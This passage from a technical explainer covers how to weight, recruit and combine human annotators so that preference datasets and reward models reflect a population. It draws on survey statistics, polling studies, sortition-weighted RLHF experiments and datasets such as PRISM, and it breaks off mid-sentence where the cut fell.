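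Weights that balance the annotator groups across the whole dataset can also leave them unbalanced within individual topics. If A annotators judge nearly all the medical prompts and B annotators nearly all the political ones, then even after pool-level weighting, nearly all the judgments on each topic come from one group. The developer should therefore check the weighted group shares for each kind of prompt.

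### Choosing a weighting method

Post-stratification becomes difficult with several traits, because it needs a weight for every combination. Two genders, five age bands, four levels of education and four regions make 160 combinations, and a pool of 63 people would leave at least 97 of them empty. Other methods need less population data or make stronger assumptions.

| Method | What it requires | Main assumption | Where it fits |
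|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Population share of every combination of traits | Recruits are typical of their combination | A few traits, with enough annotators in each combination |
| Raking | Population totals for each trait separately | As above, and the combinations follow the pool's pattern | Several traits, with only separate totals known |
| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | Population share of every combination | The model of people's answers is correct | Many thinly filled combinations and a few important questions |
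| RDS degree weights | Each person's number of contacts | Chance of recruitment is proportional to contacts | Referral pools where well-connected people judge differently |
| Heckman's selection model | Data on people who declined, and something that affected only whether people joined | A specified statistical link between joining and answering | Suspected selection on unmeasured traits |

**Raking** adjusts the weights to match the target population on one trait at a time, and repeats until the weighted totals match on every trait. Suppose that half of the target population is in group A and 40% is under 35, and that the pool has 100 annotators.

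| | Pool | Match groups | Match ages | Match groups again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 35 | 50 | 35.7 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| A, 35 or over | 20 | 14.3 | 27.7 | 28.6 |
| B, under 35 | 20 | 33.3 | 19.3 | 18.7 |
| B, 35 or over | 10 | 16.7 | 32.3 | 31.3 |

Matching the ages shifts the group totals slightly, but after the last step both sets of totals are within 0.1 points of their targets. The weights for combinations of age and group can still be wrong. For example, a population with 10% young A members and 30% young B members has the same totals, but young B members would get only 19% of the weight here instead of 30%. *Making online polls more accurate* (2025), a review of these methods for election polling, recommends raking when a researcher has only separate totals.

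The review also covers propensity weighting, which needs a second, representative sample with the same traits recorded. The researcher combines the two samples, fits a model that estimates each person's probability of being in the volunteer sample, and weights each volunteer by one over that probability. A "doubly robust" estimate combines these weights with a model of the answers and is correct in large samples if either model is right.

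**Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP)** predicts the answer for each combination of traits, then averages the predictions using population shares. Where a combination $c$ has few people, the model pulls its estimate towards the overall average $\hat\mu$:

$$\tilde\mu_c = \frac{\hat\mu_c + \delta_c\,\hat\mu}{1+\delta_c}, \qquad \delta_c = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c\,\sigma_b^2}$$

Here $\hat\mu_c$ is the average answer of the $n_c$ people in the combination, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance among their answers, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between combinations. In the running example, $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.16 and $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.09. If the pool had only two B annotators and both rejected $y$, the raw estimate for group B would be 0%, and the formula would raise it to about 24%. With 19 B annotators and a raw estimate of 20%, the formula would give 23%. Real applications use many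 more than two groups because the method has to estimate the variance between them.

MRP needs a separate model for each question, which is manageable for a pollster forecasting one election but harder for a preference dataset with thousands of different pairs. The method is better suited to estimating the population's view on a few kinds of contested prompt. The developer can compare those estimates with the reward model's predictions.

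**RDS degree weights** are the weights used in respondent-driven sampling, equal to one over each person's number of contacts. Suppose half the eligible people have 20 contacts and prefer $y$ 60% of the time, and the other half have 10 contacts and prefer it 40% of the time. A long referral chain would be two-thirds well-connected people, so the unweighted estimate of support for $y$ would be 53%, and the weights would correct it to 50%.

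Weights based on the number of contacts change estimates little when that number is unrelated to the answer. In the Colorado Springs network, Goel and Salganik found only a weak relationship between the two for ten of 13 traits, and weighting hardly improved accuracy for those ten. The relationship was stronger for drug dealing, sex work and unemployment, and weighting reduced the typical error for these by 6, 9 and 13 percentage points.

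An annotator pool that includes much of a small specialty needs different weights. Yauck, Moodie and colleagues (2021) write in *General regression methods for respondent-driven sampling data* that degree weights can be badly biased when the sample is a large part of the population. An alternative that accounts for each person joining only once performs better, but it requires knowing the population's size. They add that weighting is straightforward for averages but more disputed for regression. Reward models are a form of regression, so the dispute applies to them too.

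**James Heckman's selection model**, developed in the 1970s, addresses the case where B recruits differ from the rest of group B. It has one equation for whether a person joins and another for their answer, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. To estimate that correlation, the researcher needs something that changes who joins without changing what anyone prefers, such as a sign-up bonus of random size.

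Suppose people rate their preference for $y$ on a 100-point scale, with 50 as neutral. With a small bonus, 10% of those invited join and their average is 67.6. With a large one, 40% join and the average is 59.7. If the unexplained parts follow a joint normal distribution, the average among those who join is

$$\mu + \kappa\,\lambda(q), \qquad \lambda(q) = \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)}{q}$$

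where $\mu$ is the average for everyone invited, $q$ is the share who join, $\kappa$ measures the link between joining and preference, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. $\lambda$ is 1.755 for the small bonus and 0.966 for the large one. Solving the two equations gives $\kappa \approx 10$ and $\mu \approx 50$, so the people invited have no preference on average.

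This answer depends heavily on the assumed distribution, because the data stop at 40% participation. If the average instead fell in a straight line as more people joined, it would reach 44 at full participation, and the developer would conclude that people slightly disliked $y$. Heckman's model was built for continuous outcomes, so forced choices need a variant of it. A random bonus is useful even without the model. If raising it changes the average answer within a recorded group, the people who join are not typical of that group.

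### How much bias weighting removes in opinion polls

Pollsters can measure how well weighting works because official figures exist for some of their questions. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) analysed more than 30,000 interviews that three companies had conducted with online volunteers in 2016. They adjusted the samples using raking, propensity weighting, matching (keeping the volunteers who most resemble members of a reference sample) and combinations of the three. They then compared the resulting estimates with 24 benchmarks from US federal surveys.

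| Adjustment | Average bias |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 points |
| Raking on demographics and political traits | 6.3 points |
| Best method tested, with the same traits | 6.0 points |

The best adjustment removed about 30% of the bias. The choice of traits to adjust for mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity cut the bias by 1.4 points, whereas no method improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people shrank the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias after raking stayed at 6.3 points.

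The best traits to weight by depended on the question. On political engagement, where the volunteers were furthest from the benchmarks, the average bias was 22.3 points. Demographic weighting reduced it by 2.9 points, and weighting that included political traits reduced it by 11.7. On personal finance, including the political traits made the estimates slightly worse. A single set of weights for a whole preference dataset could similarly improve the labels on one topic and worsen them on another.

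The small gain from demographics may understate what a developer could expect, because the companies had already filled demographic quotas. Their samples had less imbalance left to correct than an annotator pool recruited without quotas would.

Samples recruited in different ways can differ in accuracy even after identical weighting. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes six surveys of about 5,000 US adults each, conducted in 2021. Three used volunteers, and three used panels recruited by post from random addresses. After the same weighting, the volunteer samples had an average error of 5.8 percentage points across 28 benchmarks, compared with 2.6 for the panels.

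The volunteer samples had their largest average errors for groups that often need extra weight, including adults under 30 (11.2 points) and Hispanic adults (10.8 points). Many respondents seemed to be answering carelessly. In the volunteer samples, 8% of all respondents and 19% of those recorded as Hispanic said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the panels.

Giving annotators extra weight amplifies their careless answers as well as their sincere ones. If a fifth of B annotators' answers were coin flips, their measured support for $y$ would rise from 20% to 26%, and the weighted share would rise from 50% to 53%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would produce $y$ about 77% of the time. Sen and Lahiri make the general point in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* that corrections for selection bias are reliable only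 when the answers are accurate.

Weighting has also worked well. Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026), in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, asked Twitter users and a random sample of Americans the same political questions. The Twitter users were younger and more liberal. After the Twitter sample was weighted by demographics, psychological and technology-related traits, and ideology, the two samples matched on 25 of 27 attitudes.

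Ideology is an unusually good predictor of political attitudes, and few developers know of a trait that predicts taste in chatbot answers equally well. The study's standard was also easier to meet, because it compared one survey with another instead of with official figures, and because weighting an analytic sample of 822 Twitter users makes real differences harder to detect.

### Training models on reweighted annotations

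Polls are a test of whether weights correct an average. Eckman and colleagues tested whether weights also correct a trained model, using a method they call Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). The developer computes post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each annotation that many times. The training code doesn't need to change.

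The team started from 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real judgments of whether it was offensive and whether it was hateful. They then simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of annotator. If a share $p$ of the real annotators had called a tweet offensive, type A did so with probability $p - b$ and type B with probability $p + b$, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The offset $b$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.3.

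| Training data | Annotations per tweet | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 12 | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 2,000 of the tweets, repeating each run with five random seeds. On 500 held-out tweets, they measured the average distance between the predicted probability of offensive language and the share of annotators who labeled the tweet offensive. They also computed the F1 score, a measure of yes-or-no accuracy that penalizes missed cases and false alarms.

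For offensive language, models trained on the unbalanced data were poorly calibrated, and their calibration error grew with $b$. With PAIR, calibration stayed close to that of models trained on the representative data at every offset. F1 scores fell for all four datasets as $b$ rose but hardly differed between them, so comparing F1 scores alone would again have missed the skew.

The results for hate speech were unclear. PAIR performed about the same as the unbalanced data, and the representative data gave the worst calibration for offsets from 0.1 to 0.2. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech, which made up 16.7% of labels, and to the design of the simulation.

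The limit at zero probably contributed. If 5% of the real annotators called a tweet hateful and $b$ is 0.2, type A's probability of calling it hateful is 0 and type B's is 25%. The simulated population's share is then 12.5%, but the calibration measure appears to use the original 5% as the truth. An unbalanced pool with twice as many A as B annotators gives 8.3%, which looks better than the balanced pool's 12.5% only because the measure uses the wrong true value. On tweets where the real annotators split between 40–60 and 60–40, the limits do not apply, and PAIR improved calibration for hate speech as well.

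The PAIR experiment had favourable conditions, because the simulated annotators differed only by type and the team knew each annotator's type. The three B annotators were therefore typical of type B by construction. The experiment also used single texts, so extending its results to pairwise preferences is an inference.

Rounding the weights needs care where a policy will later magnify small errors. For the 70% pool, rounding to one copy of each A annotation and two of each B annotation leaves A with 54% of the data. The share favouring $y$ is then 52.3%, and a policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce $y$ 72% of the time. Using three copies of each A annotation and seven of each B annotation would match the weights exactly. Copies add no information, so the developer should leave them out of sample-size calculations and never split copies of the same annotation between training and test data.

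Sana, Wu and Wells tested weights on preference training itself, in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Their method, the Soft Panel, borrows from citizens' assemblies, whose organizers choose members by lottery, subject to demographic quotas. They defined such a lottery over PRISM's annotators, with panels of 145 people and quotas based on seven traits of US adults. Among the lotteries that met the quotas, an algorithm picked the one that made the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

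Each annotator's chance of selection, $\pi_i$, becomes their weight. If $L_i$ is the average loss on annotator $i$'s comparisons and each panel has $k$ members, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

which the team proves is the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. The Soft Panel thus uses everyone's data, unlike the companion method of training on one drawn panel.

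Horvitz and Thompson divide by an inclusion probability, while the Soft Panel multiplies by an inclusion probability, because the two probabilities describe different events. Horvitz and Thompson use the probability that a member of the population entered the existing sample, which is high for over-represented groups. The Soft Panel uses the probability that someone already in the pool would be selected for a balanced panel, which is low for those groups because many people compete for the same places.

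With 44 annotators in group A and 19 in group B, a lottery for a panel of ten from each group gives each A annotator a 0.23 chance of selection and each B annotator a 0.53 chance. These chances have the same ratio as the post-stratification weights, 2.3. Weighting annotators by the inverse of their chances would instead raise group A's share of the weight from 70% to 84%. With several traits, the lottery matches the population's total for each trait separately, so, like raking, it can get the combinations of traits wrong.

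The team trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then ranked their answers against principles that a representative group of Americans had written. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, the Soft Panel's answer beat the unweighted model's 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The advantage was smaller at the two smaller sizes.

The effect is small, and demographic weights may not be the whole cause. The Soft Panel also divides each annotator's weight by their number of comparisons, and the unweighted model appears to lack that step. Part of the gain could therefore come from limiting the influence of prolific annotators. A comparison with equal weight per annotator and no demographic adjustment would separate the two effects. The interval reflects variation between test questions, so it does not measure how much the result would change in a second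 training run.

The later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and concludes that the benefit depends on the dataset. The Soft Panel did relatively better where selecting a panel would have discarded a lot of good data.

### Why large networks can ignore the weights

A trained network may not reflect the weights given to its training examples, as a weighted average always does. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks assigned more of the doubtful images to the more heavily weighted class. After 1,000 passes over the data, the share of images they labelled as dogs no longer varied with the weights. The effect of weighting also faded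 when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases.

Weights matter when a model has to trade one error against another, and a network large enough to fit every training example faces no such trade. In a reward model, suppose each pair has one judgment. A comparison with weight $w$ and score gap $\Delta$ in the chosen output's favour has the loss

$$w \log\big(1+e^{-\Delta}\big) \;\approx\; e^{-(\Delta - \log w)} \quad \text{for large } \Delta$$

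Raising $\Delta$ lowers this loss whatever the weight. Giving B's comparisons 2.3 times the weight of A's has the same effect as requiring score gaps that are 0.85 larger. That increase matters when typical gaps are about 1 but hardly matters when they have grown to 20.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading theoretically. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, long training leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side, regardless of the weights. Copying an example doesn't change its position, so it doesn't move the boundary, and PAIR's copies would have no lasting effect in this case either.

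Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, both restored some of the weights' influence. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on a regularization setting unrelated to the population.

The problem may come more from the loss function than from the size of the network. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly, roughly as $1/\Delta^\alpha$ for large $\Delta$. With $\alpha = 1$, a comparison with twice the weight needs twice the gap to reach the same loss, however large the gaps become. In image experiments, the weighted version of the new loss beat the weighted standard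 loss by up to 9% in accuracy. The paper's theory favoured weights equal to the cube of the usual ratio, which for the 70% pool would make a B comparison count nearly 13 times as much as an A comparison.

That remedy suits classifiers, where only the winning class matters. If a reward model were trained with the slower loss, its score gaps would no longer match the log-odds of people's choices, so they would not translate directly into the share of people who prefer each response.

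None of these experiments used reward models, which are probably less exposed to the problem. Developers usually train them for a single pass over the data, and the weights still have an effect that early in training. Overlapping judgments also protect against the problem. If two annotators disagree about a pair, no score gap fits both judgments, so however long training lasts, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the weighted share of judgments. Datasets with one judgment per pair, like most of InstructGPT's, lack this protection.

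A developer can check for fading by training weighted and unweighted reward models and measuring the tilt towards A at several points in training. For the 70% pool, the tilt should be about 12 points without weights and near zero with them. If the weighted model's tilt starts near zero and then rises, the developer can stop training earlier or collect overlapping judgments. The developer can also drop some of group A's comparisons, since this changes which examples the network has to fit, but it discards data already paid for.

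## Recruiting a wider pool

Giving more weight to ten annotators from group B doesn't provide any more information about that group. In a pool of 90 A and 10 B annotators, the weighted share preferring $y$ typically differs from the true share by 6.7 percentage points. With 50 from each group, the typical error is 4.0 points. A weighted pool with the original proportions would need about 278 annotators to match that precision. Recruitment can also add people from groups that weighting cannot represent because they are missing from the pool.

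### What each design repairs

| Design | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | Unknown chances of selection | Differences between people who accept and people who decline |
| Quotas | Recorded groups in the wrong proportions | Differences between recruits and the rest of their group |
| Lottery among volunteers | Recruiters' discretion within a quota | Differences between volunteers and everyone else |
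| Seeds from several groups | Bias towards one seed's group, and part of the clustering | Referrers' preferences among their contacts |
| Limit on referrals per person | Wide, shallow referral trees | Homophily |
| Limit on judgments per annotator | Dominance by a few prolific people | Any skew in who joined |
| Answer keys from several groups | Tests that favour one group's taste | Any skew among the applicants |

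To draw a probability sample, a developer starts with a list that covers the population, such as postal addresses, and invites people from it at random, without having to guess which traits matter. This is expensive, and many of those invited decline. In Pew Research Center's comparison, panels recruited this way still had less than half the error of volunteer samples when both were weighted the same way. The annotators in the large preference datasets described below all came from online platforms instead.

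Quotas set how many people from each group join, but a recruiter can fill them with whoever replies first or with friends of people already hired. Choosing members by lottery removes that discretion. The lottery Sana, Wu and Wells used for the Soft Panel also gives people with identical recorded traits the same chance of selection.

The variance of an estimate from a referral pool depends on both the number of seeds and the number of referrals per person. The table applies Rohe's variance formula to 63 people in the running example, where nine in ten referrals stay within a group. The calculation assumes that the seeds are drawn at random from the population.

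| How the 63 people join | Worth in random people, group shares | Worth in random votes on $y$ and $y'$ |
|---|---|---|
| One seed, two referrals per person | 3.5 | 9 |
| One seed, one referral per person | 7.5 | 17 |
| Nine seeds, two referrals per person, two waves | 13 | 27 |
| No referrals | 63 | 63 |

Nine seeds from the developer's own circle would do less good, because they would resemble one another.

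Wider recruitment achieves little if the entry test removes the newcomers. In the earlier example, a test keyed to group A's answers passed 74% of A applicants and under 1% of B applicants. If the test instead had six contested items, three keyed to each group's majority, and required four matches, about 29% of each group would pass. This test would be even-handed but wasteful, because it would reject most applicants for their tastes or by chance. It would be better to have members of each group write answer keys separately and to score applicants only on items where the keys agree. The other items are contested, so they belong in the preference dataset.

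Developers can also ask a wider public about the standards behind such keys. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the company's published specification, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to disagreements. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs contested prompts with crowdsourced scoring criteria, so developers can see why people preferred an answer as well as which one they chose.

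### Asking for referrals outside the referrer's circle

Choosing seeds from several groups requires knowing what the groups are. *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling* (Khabbazian, Hanlon and colleagues, 2016) proposes anti-cluster sampling, which avoids this requirement by changing which contacts participants are asked to refer. The researcher flips a coin. If it lands heads, the researcher asks the participant to refer contacts who don't know many of the participant's other contacts. If it lands tails, the researcher asks for contacts who know many people the participant doesn't.

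Both requests favour connections between separate circles, because within a close circle most people know one another. Suppose a lawyer's ten eligible contacts are nine colleagues who all know one another and a friend who knows none of them. A random referral goes to the friend one time in ten. Khabbazian and colleagues model the heads request as picking a random pair of contacts who don't know each other and referring one of the two. Every such pair includes the friend, so the friend gets half the referrals.

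In the full model, the chance that person $i$ refers person $j$ is proportional to

$$W_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(u_{ij} + u_{ji})$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if they know each other and 0 if not, and $u_{ij}$ is the number of $i$'s contacts whom $j$ does not know. The heads request contributes $u_{ij}$ and the tails request $u_{ji}$. The coin flip makes $W_{ij}$ equal to $W_{ji}$, and this symmetry allows researchers to calculate each person's long-run chance of recruitment and hence a survey weight. They would need to ask participants more than the usual question about how many people they know.

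The effect on the running example can be large. Suppose everyone knows 90% of their own group and 10% of the other, so that $\lambda_2$ is 0.8 under random referral. For a contact in the same group, the sum $u_{ij}+u_{ji}$ is proportional to $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. For a contact in the other group, it is proportional to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The share of referrals that stay within the group becomes

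$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.18}{0.9 \times 0.18 + 0.1 \times 0.82} \approx 0.66$$

and $\lambda_2$ falls to 0.33. With one seed in group A and two referrals per person, the pool of 63 would be about 52% A instead of 71%. With a random seed, its votes on $y$ and $y'$ would be worth about 44 independent ones instead of 9.

The gain depends on how tightly knit the groups are. If everyone knew only 9% of their own group and 1% of the other, nine in ten contacts would still be within the group, but the request would lower $\lambda_2$ only from 0.80 to 0.79. In a sparse network, two people who know each other share few acquaintances whether or not they belong to the same group, so the request barely distinguishes contacts inside the group from those outside it. The request could still help a chain leave a small circle, such as a single firm.

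Khabbazian and colleagues prove that $\lambda_2$ falls in model networks made of equally sized groups, and that in large networks of this kind any two people in a chain become less alike on average. They also simulated the design on four school friendship networks of about 2,000 to 2,500 students each, where it reduced the covariance between sampled students' genders by 75% to 89%. Estimates from a sample of 5% of a school often varied about as little as those from an ordinary referral sample of 10%.

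The design had not been tested on real participants when it was published. Its designers warn that a more demanding request could produce fewer referrals, and nobody knows how closely people would follow it. Recruiting annotators this way is harder still because expert marketplaces encourage people to refer and vouch for former colleagues, the kind of contacts that anti-cluster requests try to avoid.

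### Datasets built for breadth

PRISM, the dataset behind several of the audits above, began with 1,500 participants from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 300 people each in the UK and the US to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They also ran 33 further national studies, with quotas to keep large countries from dominating their regions. Participants talked with 21 language models and rated the replies, without guidelines on what made a reply good. They earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes.

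Kirk and colleagues also tested how the choice of participants affects which model ranks highest. When they drew random samples of 100 people, none of the top ten models was a clear favourite. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since the rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100.

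In a more controlled test, they let a sample choose its highest-rated model and measured how a wider population rated that choice. They repeated this many times with samples of 10 to 100 people from the census-matched groups, and with samples of 100 containing only men, only White people, or only people aged 45 and over. Smaller samples more often chose a model that the population rated poorly. In the US, all-male samples also chose worse for the whole population than mixed samples of the same size. All-White samples, however, appeared to choose better for the population on average while choosing worse for its non-White members, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred the narrower sample.

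PRISM is still skewed. All its participants spoke English, over 65% were White, and the UK and US supplied more than 40% of them. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, about two thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Zhang and colleagues, who collected it, hired annotators through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement directly instead of inferring it from similar prompts. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each of the dataset's five countries.

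Their main finding is that the outputs annotators see match only some people's preferences. In a separate survey, 15,000 people in the same countries chose among replies to everyday prompts. The replies expressed different values, such as tradition against secular reasoning, or economic security against self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

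Annotators can choose only among the replies they are shown. Among sets of four replies sampled in the ordinary way, only 15% contained a reply with traditional values, and 30% contained one that stressed security. Asking one model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The team then fine-tuned models on each kind of reply, with GPT-4o standing in for annotators who held a particular value. Models trained on ordinary replies expressed that value hardly more often than the originals, while those trained on varied replies beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. In the running example, a balanced pool would teach the reward model little about $y$ if the starting model always produced $y'$.

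In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in the UK and US, with separate recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. A pool balanced only on ethnicity and politics would have missed the age differences, which were the largest. The study evaluated finished models, so applying its results to training data is an inference.

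*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses survey data to include people whom online platforms rarely reach. It selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries from an international values survey with nationally representative samples. Language models turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas with a preferred and a rejected reply, producing about 500,000 comparisons. Training on these comparisons brought a model's answers closer to countries' measured cultural profiles, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives. However, the comparisons come from only 2,000 people, who never saw the replies. The conversion also lost some information, since a classifier could identify a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers but 78% of the time from the synthetic preferences.

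Wider recruitment does not remove tastes that most people share. For *PRISM-X*, 530 of PRISM's participants returned two years later to compare models. A model trained on everyone's pooled preferences did almost as well with them as one adapted to each individual, but training also made both models more flattering. By contrast, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that annotators in Community Alignment's English data picked the more agreeable reply about as often as the less agreeable one (16.5% and 15.7% of comparisons). The two datasets differ in their outputs and tasks as well as their annotators, so recruitment may not explain the difference.

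### Training on a panel drawn by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells tested whether a small, balanced pool can beat a much larger one. They drew one panel of 145, which they call the Hard Panel, from PRISM's 1,394 annotators with usable preferences. Its quotas reflected the US adult population in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and no larger panel could meet them all.

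The team trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. They judged the models against a public "constitution" of 75 principles, which about 1,000 broadly representative US adults had written by proposing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table gives the results for the largest models. A model's score is the average number of rival answers, out of four, ranked below its own.

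| Training data | Annotators | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel (everyone, reweighted) | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time, with a 95% interval of 60.2% to 63.4%, despite having a tenth of the data. It beat the US sample's model 57.6% of the time. The three models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. The Hard Panel's lead over the US sample grew with model size, but its lead over the full pool did not grow steadily, measuring 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 points across the three sizes.

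These are large differences, but the panel's make-up may not explain all of them. Every model received 3,538 training updates, which meant two passes over the full pool's data but about 20 over the panel's. The panel's model also moved about 15% further from its starting parameters. To check whether this explained the result, the team retrained the panel's model for 2,200 updates and the US sample's for 2,100, so that their parameters changed as much as the full-pool model's. The order stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the full pool shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50.

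The check rules out the size of the parameter change as the main explanation, but not repetition, because the retrained model still saw each of the panel's pairs about 12 times. All the models started from versions of Llama without instruction training, so extra passes might have taught the panel's model to answer questions more clearly, whoever had supplied the preferences. Training on 145 annotators drawn at random from the pool, for the same number of updates, would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of who the annotators were.

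Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK. Yet the model trained on its data followed an American constitution better than the model trained on PRISM's US sample. Perhaps the extra quotas on religion, education and other traits mattered more than country. Training also gave every panel member equal influence, whereas prolific annotators in the US sample seem to have had more influence than others.

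The team drew only one panel, so the reported interval does not show how much another draw would change the outcome. If 145 annotators, each equally likely to prefer $y$ or $y'$, judged the pair once, the share preferring $y$ would typically differ from 50% by 3.3 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, errors of that size in opposite directions could lead one panel's policy to choose $y$ 79% of the time and another's to choose it 21%.

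Using GPT-5.2 as the judge adds uncertainty. Its five rankings of each question agreed closely with one another, but Americans might still disagree with them. Longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons, so length had only a small effect. In the later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the Hard Panel again gave the best result on PRISM, but the benefit of balancing the pool depended on the dataset.

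### Selection within the quotas

A quota controls how many annotators from group B join, but not which ones. If the B members who join prefer $y$ half the time, as in the earlier weighting example, a pool with equal numbers from each group still favours $y$ 65% of the time instead of 50%. Recruiting more people under the same quotas would only make the 65% estimate more precise. The online volunteers in Mercer, Lau and Kennedy's study had also met demographic quotas, and their unweighted answers were off by 8.4 points on average.

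*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that 550 annotators showed similar preferences across every recorded demographic group, so quotas on those traits would have changed the average very little. But people who chose to do annotation work could resemble one another across groups and still differ from people who didn't, so this similarity does not show that the pool is representative.

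A developer can look for such selection by filling the same quota through several channels, such as a crowdwork platform, a community organization and mailed invitations. If B annotators from different channels disagree on contested pairs, at least one channel is recruiting atypical members. Agreement is more reassuring when the channels reach very different people.

### The price of another annotator

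Buying another comparison from an existing annotator is cheaper than recruiting a new annotator, but it may add very little. With the running example's correlation of 0.36 between one person's judgments, an annotator's 21st judgment adds about 0.01 of an independent vote, while a new annotator's first judgment adds one full vote. If a comparison costs $1, a developer could pay up to about $100 to recruit a new person for a single comparison and still get better value than from the 21st judgment.

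Published prices for human comparisons are often lower. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.67 for a comparison bought through a Google service, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a range of $0.10 to $0.70. The cost of adding a person varies more, because it includes finding, testing and training them. If $C_{\text{new}}$ is that cost and $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the price of a comparison, the number of comparisons per annotator that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget is

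$$c^* = \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{comp}}} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

The table shows what $10,000 would buy at $1 a comparison, with $\rho = 0.36$ and independently recruited annotators. The recruitment costs are hypothetical.

| Cost of adding an annotator | Best number of comparisons each | Independent votes at that number | Independent votes at 1,000 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
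| $9 | 4 | 1,479 | 27 |
| $100 | 13 | 216 | 25 |
| $900 | 40 | 28 | 15 |

Even when recruiting an annotator costs $900, collecting 1,000 comparisons from each person halves the value of the budget. The best number of comparisons per person applies to one kind of contested prompt, so an annotator can reasonably do more in total if the work covers several kinds. The best number is also higher where people mostly agree. With a correlation of 0.05 and a recruitment cost of $9, it would be 13 instead of 4.

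The formula accounts only for precision, so the developer still has to choose where to recruit. Adding 80 typical members of group B to the pool of 90 A and 10 B annotators would lower the expected share preferring $y$ from 74% to 50%.

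## Changing how conflicting preferences are combined

Adding 80 typical members of group B would balance the pool in the running example, but a model trained on a balanced pool can still be one-sided. Policy training with a small $\beta$ greatly enlarges any majority in the labels, and the reward model's Borda ranking ignores how much each person gains or loses. Both effects come from how training combines preferences, and several methods change that step.

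### Matching output shares to people's preferences

The KL penalty does two jobs. It keeps the policy's text close to what the starting model would write, and it rewards variety. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in a method they call Soft Preference Learning, which maximizes

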